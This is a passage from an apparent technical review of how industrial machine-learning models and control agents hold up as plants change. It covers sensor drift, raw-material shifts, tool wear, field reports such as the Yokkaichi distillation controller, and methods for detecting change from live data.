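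Platte and colleagues measure precision, which for one location is the share of the model's predictions of that location that are correct, and average it over all locations. They trained networks with 112 different settings and tested each setting in three ways:

| Test data from the first visits | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the training recordings | 0.992 |
| Phone absent from training | 0.797 |
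| Phone and person absent from training | 0.532 |

The random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person when compared setting by setting. All these recordings come from the first visits, so the 34 months did not contribute to the 0.41 figure.

Near-duplicate samples were again part of the problem. The networks read windows of up to 14 seconds, and 14-second windows that start a fiftieth of a second apart share 99.86% of their readings. The random split was also a poor guide for choosing settings. Among the 96 settings with which the networks learned anything useful, the ranking on the random split had almost no relation to the rankings on the other two tests, which agreed closely with each other (a rank correlation of 0.82).

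Platte and colleagues returned to the mine 34 months after the first recordings and tested the old networks without retraining them. They could reach only 42 of the 95 classes, so they calculated precision for those 42. Because training a network involves chance, they had trained one design 299 times. The 5% quantile, the precision that 95% of these runs exceeded, was 0.39, or 16.5 times the 0.024 expected from guessing. During the first visits, the 5% quantile for the same design was 0.95 on a phone not used in training.

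They use this quantile because an average can hide a serious risk. Another design had an average precision of 0.33 in the first tests, but 34 of its 77 training runs had failed completely. A company that trained it once would have had a 44% chance of installing a useless model.

The return visit took place almost three years later, with a phone model that did not exist during training. The phone was carried by a person whose recordings Platte and colleagues had held out in the earlier test of a new person. However, the paper's tables list the 299 runs as holding out a phone, not a person, so their training data may have included this person. For 71 runs of a design that did hold out the person, the 5% quantile was slightly higher, at 0.42.

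For the most successful way of representing the magnetic field, Platte and colleagues divided the decline into causes. Median precision across 63 networks fell from 0.656 to 0.187 when they counted all 95 classes, a drop of 47 percentage points:

| Part of the decline | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Classes that nobody could reach on the return visit | 23.5 |
| Confusion with the next stretch of the mine | 21.4 |
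| Remainder | 2.1 |

The first part comes from the scoring, which counts a class that nobody visits as zero. The confusion between neighbouring stretches could be partly an error in the labels, because the mine's location markers had gone and the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks. But counting a neighbouring stretch as correct also rewards guessing, and Platte and colleagues estimate that guessing could produce about half of the resulting gain. They therefore claim only that real change in the magnetic patterns accounts for at most 23 points, the drop from 0.656 to the 0.422 achieved on the 42 classes still in reach.

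The phone was new, so even those 23 points don't measure sensor ageing. The networks' score of 0.656 was already for a person who wasn't in their training data, so the most likely causes of the difference are the new phone, changes in the magnetic field and the reconstructed markers. The return visit included only two walks, which is too few to separate these causes. The closest parallel in a factory is a plant that replaces its instruments but keeps its old model.

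### Drift rates from routine checks

A dairy shouldn't use the decline of gas classifiers to estimate drift in its thermometers, which can sit in sealed sheaths. To measure that drift, the dairy needs to record each thermometer's error at every reference check, before anyone adjusts it. Dividing the error by the time since the last adjustment gives an average drift rate. The dairy can't calculate this rate if the technician records only the reading after adjustment.

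If engineers check 200 similar thermometers once a year and find 10 that read more than one degree wrong, the share that is wrong at any moment depends on when the errors began. If each thermometer crossed the limit at a random time between checks, it was wrong for half the year on average, so about 2.5% are wrong at any moment. If knocks during the annual cleaning caused the errors just after the previous check, the share is closer to 5%. Records from a smaller plant are much less informative, because finding no bad thermometers among 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The estimate should also come from routine checks, because checking only thermometers that operators already suspected would make drift look more common than it is.

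Continuously comparing a sensor with a second one would show when the error began. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, ran pairs of cheap and more expensive sensors at five places in a university laboratory for six months. On average, the cheap thermometers read between 0.5 and 2.3 °C higher than the more expensive ones they were paired with. The minute-by-minute records can show whether a gap was growing, which a six-month average can't. They can't always show which sensor drifted, because Yun and colleagues chose the reference sensors by price and those may drift as well.

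A thermometer can also pass every check and still cause the agent to make errors. If the dairy's tolerance is 1.5 degrees, a thermometer that reads one degree high passes, but in the earlier example the agent made errors on 40% of batches with that much drift. The engineers would have to set the tolerance based on the agent's error rate at each size of drift, or record the thermometer's error at every check instead of a pass or fail.

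## Production records of changing materials, worn equipment and product mix

Many plants keep years of production data, which researchers can use to replay a model's predictions in the order the plant made its products. These records include changes that nobody arranged as an experiment, such as a supplier moving to another site. Several conditions often change at once, though, which makes causes harder to separate. Most of the studies test models that predict quality or detect worn tools, and none follows an agent that acts on the predictions.

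### Five years of batches at Merck

The Merck record covers about 1,200 batches of one chemical for semiconductor manufacturing. Gao and colleagues predicted one quality measurement of each finished batch from laboratory tests on its raw materials and from environmental conditions. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They went through the record in order and compared a model they never retrained with models they retrained every 100 batches or every five. At three or four batches a week, those intervals are six to eight months and about ten days.

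They measured each error against the gap between the plant's upper and lower control limits, its internal bounds for acceptable quality. They counted an error of up to a quarter of the gap as good and one of more than half as poor. This standard is lenient, because a model that always predicted the midpoint would do poorly only on batches outside the limits. Yet without retraining, many errors were larger than the whole gap.

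Retraining every 100 batches helped only a little, while retraining every five cut "out-of-range predictions" by about 80%, both after the supplier's move and during more than 40 months of slower change. In another analysis in the same paper, the five-batch schedule reduced poor predictions by only 25–30% after the supplier's move and 10–15% during the slower change. The paper does not explain the difference, but the second analysis seems to count runs of consecutive errors, so it may measure something else. The five-batch schedule did best in both analyses and was the most frequent one tested, so retraining after every batch might work better still.

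Gao and colleagues also compared two ways to choose the training data. A sliding window contains only the latest 100 batches, while a growing window keeps all the earlier ones too. After the supplier's move, both roughly halved the number of mediocre predictions (errors between a quarter and a half of the gap) when the model was no more than five batches out of date. During the slower change, the growing window reduced mediocre predictions by 5–15% on every retraining schedule. The sliding window was erratic, and with retraining every 100 batches it sometimes produced up to 40% more errors of a given kind than no retraining.

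Seasons may explain this last result. If 100 batches take more than half a year, engineers could train a model mostly on winter batches and then use it through the summer, whereas a growing window would still include the previous summer. Gao and colleagues likewise expect growing windows to suit recurring changes and sliding windows to suit permanent ones. They chose the 100-batch window using the same record, so another plant would have to find its own best size.

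Retuning the forest's settings at each retraining made little difference to mediocre predictions. It reduced poor ones by a further 10–20 percentage points but lengthened training by 40–60%, and the paper recommends leaving retuning out of routine updates.

### New materials or a changed relation

The supplier's move clearly changed the model's inputs. When Gao and colleagues plotted the main patterns in the raw-material tests, the batches from before and after the move formed two clusters with little overlap. They conclude that the move also changed the relation between materials and quality, but the plot can't show this because it doesn't include quality. A random forest can fail on unfamiliar materials even if that relation hasn't changed, because it has no similar batches to average.

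Leest and colleagues describe the usual tests, which look for covariate shift in the inputs and concept drift in the prediction errors. But errors can also rise because the inputs have become harder to predict from. A more direct test would compare the quality of batches from two periods with nearly identical raw-material test results. If quality differed by more than chance would explain, the relation between the recorded inputs and quality must have changed.

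There would be few such pairs after the supplier's move. The slower change leaves more overlap, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Engineers would also need about 63 batches from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in quality. That is four to five months of production even if every batch has a match, and the plant could change again in that time.

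After the supplier's move, a growing window that kept old batches worked about as well as a sliding one. This weakly suggests that the change was visible in the inputs. Decision trees can group batches with unfamiliar materials separately, so the old batches don't distort predictions for them. If the same materials had started to give different quality, the old batches would have pulled the predictions towards outdated answers. The result doesn't rule out a change in the relation between inputs and quality as well.

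### Prediction intervals near the control limits

Gao and colleagues used conformal prediction to put an interval around each estimate. In its simplest form, the method sorts the sizes of n past errors and uses the k-th smallest, e₍ₖ₎, as the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so:

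$$P\big(e_{\text{new}}\le e_{(k)}\big)\ge \frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 99 past errors and k = 90, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. Merck's version, CV+, gets the past errors from cross-validation, so engineers don't have to set batches aside.

Drift breaks the assumption about ranks. As a model becomes outdated, its new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, so they take the highest ranks too often. If the errors follow a normal distribution and their spread grows by half, a 90% interval contains the true value only 73% of the time. In the Merck record, more frequent retraining brought the share of intervals containing the true value back towards 90%. This helps in practice but doesn't restore the guarantee, because the next batch may still differ from earlier ones.

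The intervals can also serve as an alarm. The model's single predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When Gao and colleagues flagged every batch whose interval crossed a limit, they identified more than 80%. They don't report how many good batches this rule also flagged, or what share of its alarms were correct.

Those missing figures decide whether the alarm is useful. Suppose 60 of 1,200 batches are outside the limits and the intervals flag 48 of them:

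| Good batches flagged by mistake | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 | 30% |
| 40% | 504 | 10% |

The rule probably flags many more batches than the single predictions do. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the gap between the limits, so an interval centred on the prediction crosses a limit whenever the prediction is in the top or bottom quarter of the acceptable range. Engineers could get a similar alarm without conformal prediction by flagging every prediction that close to a limit. Most of the rise from 1.9% to over 80% may come from a more cautious alarm rule rather than better predictions.

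Coverage also varied with batch quality. Gao and colleagues sorted the batches by their actual quality into 20 equal groups. The intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time in the middle of the range, but less than 90% of the time near the upper control limit. They suspect that something the plant doesn't measure affects the extreme batches. Even the best possible model would show some decline, because batches often become extreme through chance effects that the inputs don't capture. The decline still matters because a plant most needs a reliable interval when a batch is close to the limit.

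The paper argues that this is less of a problem for recommendations, because the system looks for combinations of raw materials with a predicted quality near the middle of the range, where coverage was high. But the 20 groups are based on actual rather than predicted quality, so a batch that is predicted to be in the middle but ends up near the limit belongs to a group with poor coverage. Picking the most promising of many combinations also favours those with overly optimistic predictions. A replay can't show how combinations that the plant never made would have turned out.

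### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Gao and colleagues did not test a model that retrains only when a monitor detects drift. They argue that such a trigger reacts only after predictions are already poor, and that a reliable threshold is hard to set with so few batches. Since performance kept improving up to the five-batch schedule, they expect practically no further gain from triggers. The first argument applies to triggers based on prediction errors, but a trigger based on inputs can act before any outcome labels arrive.

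A study at the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm gives some evidence against their view. In *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025) used the first two minutes of readings to predict the lowest pressure that a vacuum pump would reach during a cycle of up to 20 minutes. Their best triggered version made 20 updates and had an average error below 0.51, while the best scheduled version made 30 updates and had an average error just below 0.58.

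The standard version, which did not adapt, had an error only slightly above 0.58. The scheduled updates had therefore achieved little, and the pump's behaviour may not have changed much. Bayram and colleagues also tried three trigger settings and three schedules, so comparing the best of each may overstate the difference. The steel plant gets the true pressure within minutes, while Merck gets only three or four quality results a week, so triggers could be worthwhile at one plant and not at the other.

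A trigger also doesn't necessarily show what has changed. The drift detector for metal 3D printing in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) reacts when predictions get worse, but it doesn't distinguish covariate shift from concept drift.

### Seven months of iron ore sintering

Sintering turns fine iron ore into larger pieces by heating it. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses about seven months of sintering records from a Chinese steel company, divided into 2,283 samples that each cover one two-hour production cycle. The models had to predict five laboratory test results for the product, including its iron content, from the raw materials, temperatures, pressures and machine speeds. The first 1,500 samples, about four months of production, were the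 initial training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models on the samples in random order and then in their true order. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value:

| Model | Random order | True order |
|---|---|---|
| DA-MSDL | 1.09% | 1.18% |
| Ventingformer | 1.25% | 2.79% |
| OB-ISSID | 1.31% | 13.57% |
| LSTM | 1.44% | 4.23% |
| Transformer | 1.65% | 2.25% |
| GRU-PLS | 1.74% | 4.61% |

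DA-MSDL, the paper's own method, updates itself when the inputs change. Random order hid large differences between the other methods. OB-ISSID came third in random order but last by far in true order, while the Transformer rose from fifth to second.

Even the small errors in the first row can be misleading, because some of the quality measurements hardly vary. For iron content, DA-MSDL's average error in true order was only 0.32%, but its squared error was 26% larger than that of always predicting the test period's average iron content. This constant prediction has a slight advantage because nobody would know that average in advance, but 0.32% is still clearly less impressive than it seems.

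DA-MSDL compares the inputs from the latest five cycles with those from the time of its last input-triggered update. It adjusts only the final layer of its neural network if the difference is small, and the whole network if it is large. It learns from recent samples whose laboratory results have arrived and from older samples with similar inputs. Zhao and colleagues designed it for late laboratory results, but they don't state how long the delay was in their tests, so it is unclear whether the method would work with a delay of several days.

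Without updates, the network was about as accurate as the full method at first, but its error then rose, with peaks around several of the detected input changes. This suggests that input changes are a useful sign of when to update, but it doesn't show that only the inputs changed. If the records contain the proportion of each ore but not its full composition, a new shipment could change the product's chemistry even when the recorded inputs stay the same. New labels would improve the model in either case, so the benefit of updating doesn't show whether only the inputs changed. Seven months is also too short to tell a seasonal change from a lasting one.

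Records from chip production are similarly ambiguous. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two datasets on wafers, the thin discs that chips are made from, in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*. Both the sensor readings and the measurements of the finished wafers shifted over several months. The relation between the two may have changed, but both could also shift without such a change, for example if higher readings had always gone with larger measurements.

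Choi and colleagues keep their main model fixed and add two small corrections that continue to learn. One adjusts for changes in the sensor signals' features, and the other for errors specific to a processing environment, such as one machine's chamber. On later wafers, their method improved on the best competing method by an average of 6.1% in one dataset and 10.1% in the other. In their test, the corrections received the true measurement immediately after each prediction. Chip plants typically measure only a sample of wafers, so the corrections would have less data to learn from in normal production.

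### Worn tools and an older milling machine

Jourdan ran controlled tests on a small milling machine in a university's training factory. Seven models had to tell sharp cutting tools from worn ones by the machine's vibration. To keep the amount of wear consistent, he wore the tools down with a diamond-coated file. He trained the models under one set of conditions and then changed one thing at a time:

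| Change | Average accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| Metal plate mounted slightly crooked | 95.8% |
| Different spindle motor | 83.4% |
| Cutter with three edges instead of two | 55.1% |
| Feed 10% faster | 53.7% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a feed rate only 10% higher brought the models' average accuracy close to that of guessing. The effects also varied between models. One model, a support vector classifier, had the highest accuracy with the three-edged cutter (77%) but the lowest with the faster feed (45%).

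The cause is known here. The models received vibration data but not the feed rate or the type of cutter, so changing either could alter the relation between vibration and wear. A new product mix can have a similar effect when a model isn't given the product code. But most of the new vibration data in the experiment lay outside the training range, so wear could be compared at the same vibration in only a few cases.

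For a second study, Jourdan used records from an industrial milling machine at the same university. The machine had cut 392 pockets into steel plates in summer 2020 and another 196 in winter 2022, with the same planned settings and deliberate disturbances. The models used signals from the machine's control system to predict whether a circular feature of each pocket was within tolerance. Their average accuracy was 94.1% on held-out pockets from the summer but 52.1% on pockets from the winter.

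In the winter run, 79% of the pockets were good, so a model that approved every pocket would have been 79% accurate. All eight models scored lower. The five trained on both good and bad pockets averaged 69%, while the three trained only on good ones averaged 24%, which suggests that those three rejected almost every pocket.

The proportion of good pockets had hardly changed since the summer, when it was 78%, but the signals had shifted for good and bad pockets alike. When pockets of the same quality produce different signals, the relation between signals and quality has usually changed too. The data can't confirm that change where the winter signals lie entirely outside the summer range, because no summer pockets had the same signals.

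Jourdan attributes the decline to wear, ageing and the change of season. Data from two dates on one machine can't show how much each contributed. The comparison may also exaggerate the decline. He divided the summer pockets at random into training and test data because the disturbances had occurred one after another. As with the gas sensors, a random division can make the first score too high.

### Product changeovers

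A new product can disrupt a model as much as a worn machine can. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) notes that each product variant may differ slightly in shape, texture or coating, so camera-based inspection models often need costly retraining.

A plant that makes pigments for cosmetics, food and cars passes the finished powder through a vibrating mesh, which occasionally tears and lets coarse particles into the product. Workers look for tears every two hours, but dust often hides them, and laboratory results take hours or days. Jourdan developed a system there that uses vibration sensors to detect tears and retrains at every changeover.

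In four trials on a test machine, the vibration changed visibly when someone cut the mesh. It also differed greatly between trials, even with the mesh intact, because each trial used a newly fitted mesh. A model built on data from one trial would have been of little use in the next. Jourdan expected even larger differences in production, where the type of pigment also changes.

After the plant's software reports each changeover, the system records two hours of vibration, learns this as the normal pattern and raises an alarm if the vibration later departs from it. It can't distinguish a lasting change in the sensor from a torn mesh, since both look like departures from normal. It also can't detect a tear during the first two hours, because it would learn the torn mesh's vibration as normal.

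The company installed the system on two machines in late 2023, alongside the usual manual checks. Two tears had occurred by the time of the report, and the system had detected both. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, because a system that caught only half of all tears would still catch both a quarter of the time. The report does not give the number of false alarms.

None of these production records includes a test of one model while the shares of several products change. The Merck data cover a single product, and the pigment system starts learning again with each production run. That is practical when a run lasts for days or weeks, but the dairy line may switch from ice cream mix to chocolate milk within a shift, and two hours of learning after every switch would use up much of the working day. The dairy would do better to give its agent the product code and keep the data from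 earlier runs of each product.

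## Reports from operating plants and surveys of practice

Replaying old records shows how well a model would have predicted, but not what happens when an agent acts or gives advice in a working plant. Most accounts of such agents come from the companies that built or bought them. In the longest run described here, a controller has operated a distillation tower in Japan for more than four years.

### The Yokkaichi distillation tower

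The reinforcement-learning controller at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi first ran the tower's two valves without operators from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, operators never had to take over during those 840 hours, and the tower made no product outside its specification. The controller returned to service after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had been in use for almost a year and ENEOS had officially adopted it. At Yokogawa's user conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said that it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problems caused by the model. This longer run covers each season several times, so it is better evidence of how the controller handles seasonal changes than the five-week winter trial.

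Yokogawa's accounts suggest that the April 2022 version of the model stayed unchanged until March 2023, though they don't list the versions. If so, a single model worked through a full year of weather. ENEOS staff later described work on another model, which they hoped would keep the liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to go back to the old model if the new one didn't work. The four-year record may therefore be partly due to the engineers who refined the model.

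Feedback probably explains much of this success. If a worn valve lets less through, the level misses its target and the controller can open the valve further, even though it has no information about the wear. Its training may also have helped, since the outside temperature and the feed vary every year and engineers could allow for both in the simulator. The result is good evidence that an agent can handle large changes if engineers design for them.

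The evidence is weaker for sensor drift, because feedback can't correct for an inaccurate level sensor. The published accounts include no measurements of sensor drift or valve wear. They do report that the product continued to meet the standards for shipment. This check doesn't depend on the level sensor, and a badly controlled level would probably have affected the product's quality.

The 40% saving in steam is relative to earlier manual control and counts only the steam used to maintain the level. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the controller's effect from that of other changes, such as the modifications ENEOS made during the shutdown. Separate figures for each of the four years would be needed to show whether the saving is growing or shrinking.

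Operators found it hard to tell a fault from an unfamiliar but sound decision. During the first 35 days, the controller moved the valves in ways they had never considered, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, though there turned out to be no need to stop it.

Yokogawa has since installed several such agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reports that the plant initially used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, despite changes in ambient conditions. Engineers were still evaluating the system in detail, so these early results don't show whether the savings last.

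### Cooling buildings and data centres

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested the BCOOLER controller on cooling systems at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER chose settings for the chillers and related equipment every five minutes. On alternate days, a rule-based controller from the building-management company Trane took over. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the complex.

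Both controllers ran the same chillers, with the same deposits and miscalibrated sensors, so neither benefited from running before the equipment aged. But for the same reason, the comparison can't show whether BCOOLER itself got worse. If deposits had raised energy use by 20% under both controllers, the saving would still have been 9%.

Each test lasted three months. Luo and colleagues took the mix of warmer and cooler weather as a sign that the controller would work all year, but the savings they charted for one site were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high. They could estimate a full year's saving by weighting the results for each combination of temperature and demand by how often it occurs in a year. That wouldn't work for winter conditions that the tests never reached, and some cooling plants run differently in winter, with the chillers' compressors off.

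The plants changed noticeably even in this short time. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe measure almost the same water, so their readings should nearly match. Sometimes they didn't, and the gap jumped when somebody recalibrated the chiller thermometers. Engineers also made several changes during the experiment to the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the equipment.

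BCOOLER changed as well, because its developers retrained it every day on the data collected so far. They report that it learned to allow for some miscalibrated sensors, presumably because a reading that is always off by the same amount still helps to predict energy use. But an agent that has learned to subtract two degrees from a thermometer's reading will be two degrees off once a technician fixes the thermometer. Daily retraining might correct this only slowly, because after 90 days of old readings, a week of new ones makes up about 7% of the data.

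The savings grew during one of the tests, but Luo and colleagues can't tell whether more data, software fixes or autumn weather caused the increase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial in a commercial data centre, run by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Global Data Solutions. They trained an agent on past operating records and let it control the fans and water valves of the cooling units. They report energy savings of 14–21% and no breaches of safety limits in 2,000 hours of experiments. That is about 83 days, so most of a year's conditions remain untested even if the experiments took place in different seasons.

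The agent's training records came from conventional controllers that used only a narrow range of settings, so it had few examples of anything else. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one way to fill such gaps. Meta combines records from thousands of sensors with simulated conditions that its data centres could face but haven't yet.

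In 2016, Google staff reported that following recommendations from neural networks had cut data-centre cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's.

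### Measuring savings in buildings

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling trials in real buildings. Only 16 tested reinforcement learning. Most tested model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan several steps ahead and replans after each step. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the trials used methods that could give unreliable results. The others cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer trials weighted more heavily.

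Some researchers measured savings in too small a part of the building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, report that 46 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings tested controllers in only part of a building, and that none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing between the controlled rooms and their neighbours. In a simulated example, a controller lets one part of a building get slightly colder during a five-day cold spell. Heating that part costs $1.83 (18%) less, but it draws heat from the rest of the building, which costs $1.21 more to heat. The true saving is $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's heating bill.

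The same mistake is possible in a factory. If the dairy's agent saved steam by slowing the flow of milk, the heater would look more efficient while the filling machines stood idle.

Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least seven days, and ideally for a month or longer. A month may be enough to compare two controllers in similar weather, but a slowly drifting sensor or wearing valve would hardly change in that time. Only 13 of the 104 papers gave the costs of installing, running and maintaining the controller or discussed related difficulties. A changing plant could easily raise those costs first, by taking up more of an engineer's time, while the energy savings still looked good.

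### IBM's maintenance adviser

IBM's Condition Insight is a language-model agent that gives advice but doesn't operate equipment. Ordinary software first summarises a machine's repair history and meter readings and matches them to known types of failure. A language model then explains the machine's condition, recommends actions and assigns the machine to a category such as "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data". *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as an early-access feature in a maintenance system and an evaluation on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites. The paper doesn't report how long it ran at any site. The proportions of machines in each category were similar across the sites, which is encouraging for a company with many plants but doesn't show how the system performs when one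 plant changes.

Condition Insight could save maintenance staff a lot of time. It gathers and compares information about a machine in 15–30 seconds, while staff estimated that doing this by hand takes 20–30 minutes. The 15–30 seconds don't include checking its advice, which people still have to do.

One of the paper's measures is how often the language model chose the same category as a set of fixed rules. When asked for a general summary, the model agreed with the rules for 68% of machines when it had mainly the repair history, and for 70% when it had all the evidence. After IBM's researchers added the rules' criteria to the prompt, agreement rose to 89% with the limited evidence and about 90% with all of it (91% in the text, 89% in the table). The model followed the rules better once they were in its instructions. This improvement is no evidence about drift or wear, because the test compared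 two prompts, not two periods of a plant's operation.

Agreement could even stay high while both answers were wrong, because the rules and the language model rely on the same meter readings. For readings such as temperature, one of the system's checks flags values that lie too many standard deviations from the meter's average. A steady drift raises the standard deviation as well as the readings. If the readings rise in a straight line by a total of L over a long record, the last one is L/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is L/√12:

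$$z=\frac{L/2}{L/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.7$$

With a common threshold of 3, this check would never flag the drift, however large it became. The system also checks for trends, which should reveal the drift. Someone would then have to find out whether the machine or the meter had changed.

Staff sometimes overruled the advice, mainly because of local knowledge or upcoming changes in operations, but the paper doesn't report how many times. If IBM published how often this happened each month at each site, a rise could be an early sign that the system was failing to keep up with changes in the plant. A fall would be harder to interpret, because staff might have stopped checking the advice.

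### Workshops on monitoring

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked a wider group about monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Participants included about 200 outside experts from companies and universities, and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is mainly about generative AI and not about factories, but plant engineers would recognise several of the problems.

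Participants asked how to detect when a model has become stale and whether anyone had measured its performance at the start. They also wanted thresholds for when a change requires action. Performance is easy to measure at the Yokkaichi tower because its operators know the target liquid level and how far the liquid may stray from it, but there is no such simple measure for advice on whether to replace a bearing.

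Rao and colleagues also list a lack of good ground truth, meaning outcome labels. One paper in their review describes labels after deployment as often late, expensive or unavailable. Tracking performance over a long period can help, but it takes patience and extra record-keeping.

Another participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when people act quickly on its results. If the crew on the dairy line recalibrated the thermometer after every alarm, the records would contain few bad batches, and a later reader could wrongly conclude that the thermometer hardly drifts.

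Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by topic, so the counts show how often people raised a subject, not how common the problem is. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are also probably more interested in it than most. The findings therefore can't show what share of companies monitor their AI systems, let alone what share of factories do.

A survey of how plants monitor their agents would have to define monitoring carefully. Rao and colleagues distinguish between checking that a system still works as intended and checking that its infrastructure provides a consistent service. A dairy that tracked only whether its agent was online could truthfully say it monitors the agent, even if nobody had compared its two thermometers for a year.

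### Unpublished failures

Workshop participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A supplier has good reason to publicise a controller that ran for four years, but not one that operators switched off after two months. For example, Yokogawa sponsored the article about the four-year run at Yokkaichi.

Suppose 60% of learned controllers last a year, and companies publish 30% of the successes but only 2% of the failures. Out of 1,000 installations, companies would publish 180 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 96%. If 90% of controllers lasted a year instead, the apparent rate would be 99%, so someone reading the published cases could hardly tell the two situations apart.

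Some unfavourable results get published. In the review by Khabbazi and colleagues, the results in one entry range from a 5% increase in costs to a 32.5% saving. Academic researchers may find it easier than suppliers to publish a result like that.

Companies also select processes before they install a system. Sakura said that ENEOS looked for a process with a clear control objective, useful data and frequent manual adjustments, and kept conventional controllers where they already worked well. A process with poor sensors or no agreed target might never have reached the trial stage.

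If the companies' accounts are accurate, Yokkaichi shows that a learned controller can keep working through several years of changing seasons, but another plant can't estimate its own chance of success from this one case. Suppliers could provide better evidence by listing every installation when it starts, then reporting each year which are still running, how often operators switched them off and when engineers changed the model.

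## How to detect a changed plant from live data

Past records show how often sensors drift and materials change, but not whether either has happened at a particular plant this week. To find out, engineers need live data, which come in four forms:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Within seconds | A new product, colder milk, a dead sensor | A wrong reading that looks normal |
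| The agent's outputs and actions | Within seconds | Extra effort to hold a target, unusual recommendations | Worse results from the same behaviour |
| Outcome labels | Days to years later | A rise in the error itself | Anything since the latest label |
| Reference checks | When somebody makes one | An inaccurate sensor or a worn machine | Faults in anything nobody checks |

Most of the methods described here come from research on predictive models. The closed-loop examples come from simulated plants with conventional controllers.

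### Input changes and harm

An input alarm compares recent readings with those from a period when the agent worked well. It is fast and needs no labels, but the change it detects may be harmless. Researchers often test such alarms on Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant, and one of its standard faults is a sudden change in the temperature of one feed. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a detector should not raise an alarm for this fault, because the control system compensates for it immediately. An input change can even coincide with better performance. When the eggnog season ends, the dairy's inputs change sharply, but its agent makes fewer errors because eggnog is the product it handles worst.

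In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recommend raising an alarm only when a model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make the model more expensive to run.

The size of an input change is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often track input changes because labels arrive late, but that these changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. A model may be hardly affected by losing a whole group of inputs, yet perform much worse after a short delay in updating one important input.

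Harm can also occur when the inputs don't change, for example when a new lot of raw material differs in a property that nobody measures. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) points out that detectors that use only inputs can find changes in P(x) but not in P(y|x).

The agent's actions sometimes reveal a change that is hard to see in the main measurements. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) use language-model agents to supervise a simulated reactor and distillation column, with eight conventional controllers underneath. When they made the cooling water 3 °C warmer, the column's pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar, about 1% of its normal value. But the cooling valve went from about 60% open to 69%, which left it less room to deal with the next disturbance. Their monitor can detect this change because it tracks the eight controllers' outputs as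 well as 34 measurements.

### The limits of unlabelled data

Inputs and actions are unlabelled data, since they don't include the correct answers. Suppose a model checks 1,000 bearings and classifies a bearing as worn whenever its vibration is high. Last year, engineers opened all of them and found:

| | High vibration | Low vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sound bearings | 90 | 810 |
| Worn bearings | 90 | 10 |

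The model misclassified 90 healthy bearings and 10 worn ones, an error rate of 10%. This year, 500 of the 1,000 bearings vibrate strongly, and nobody has opened any of them.

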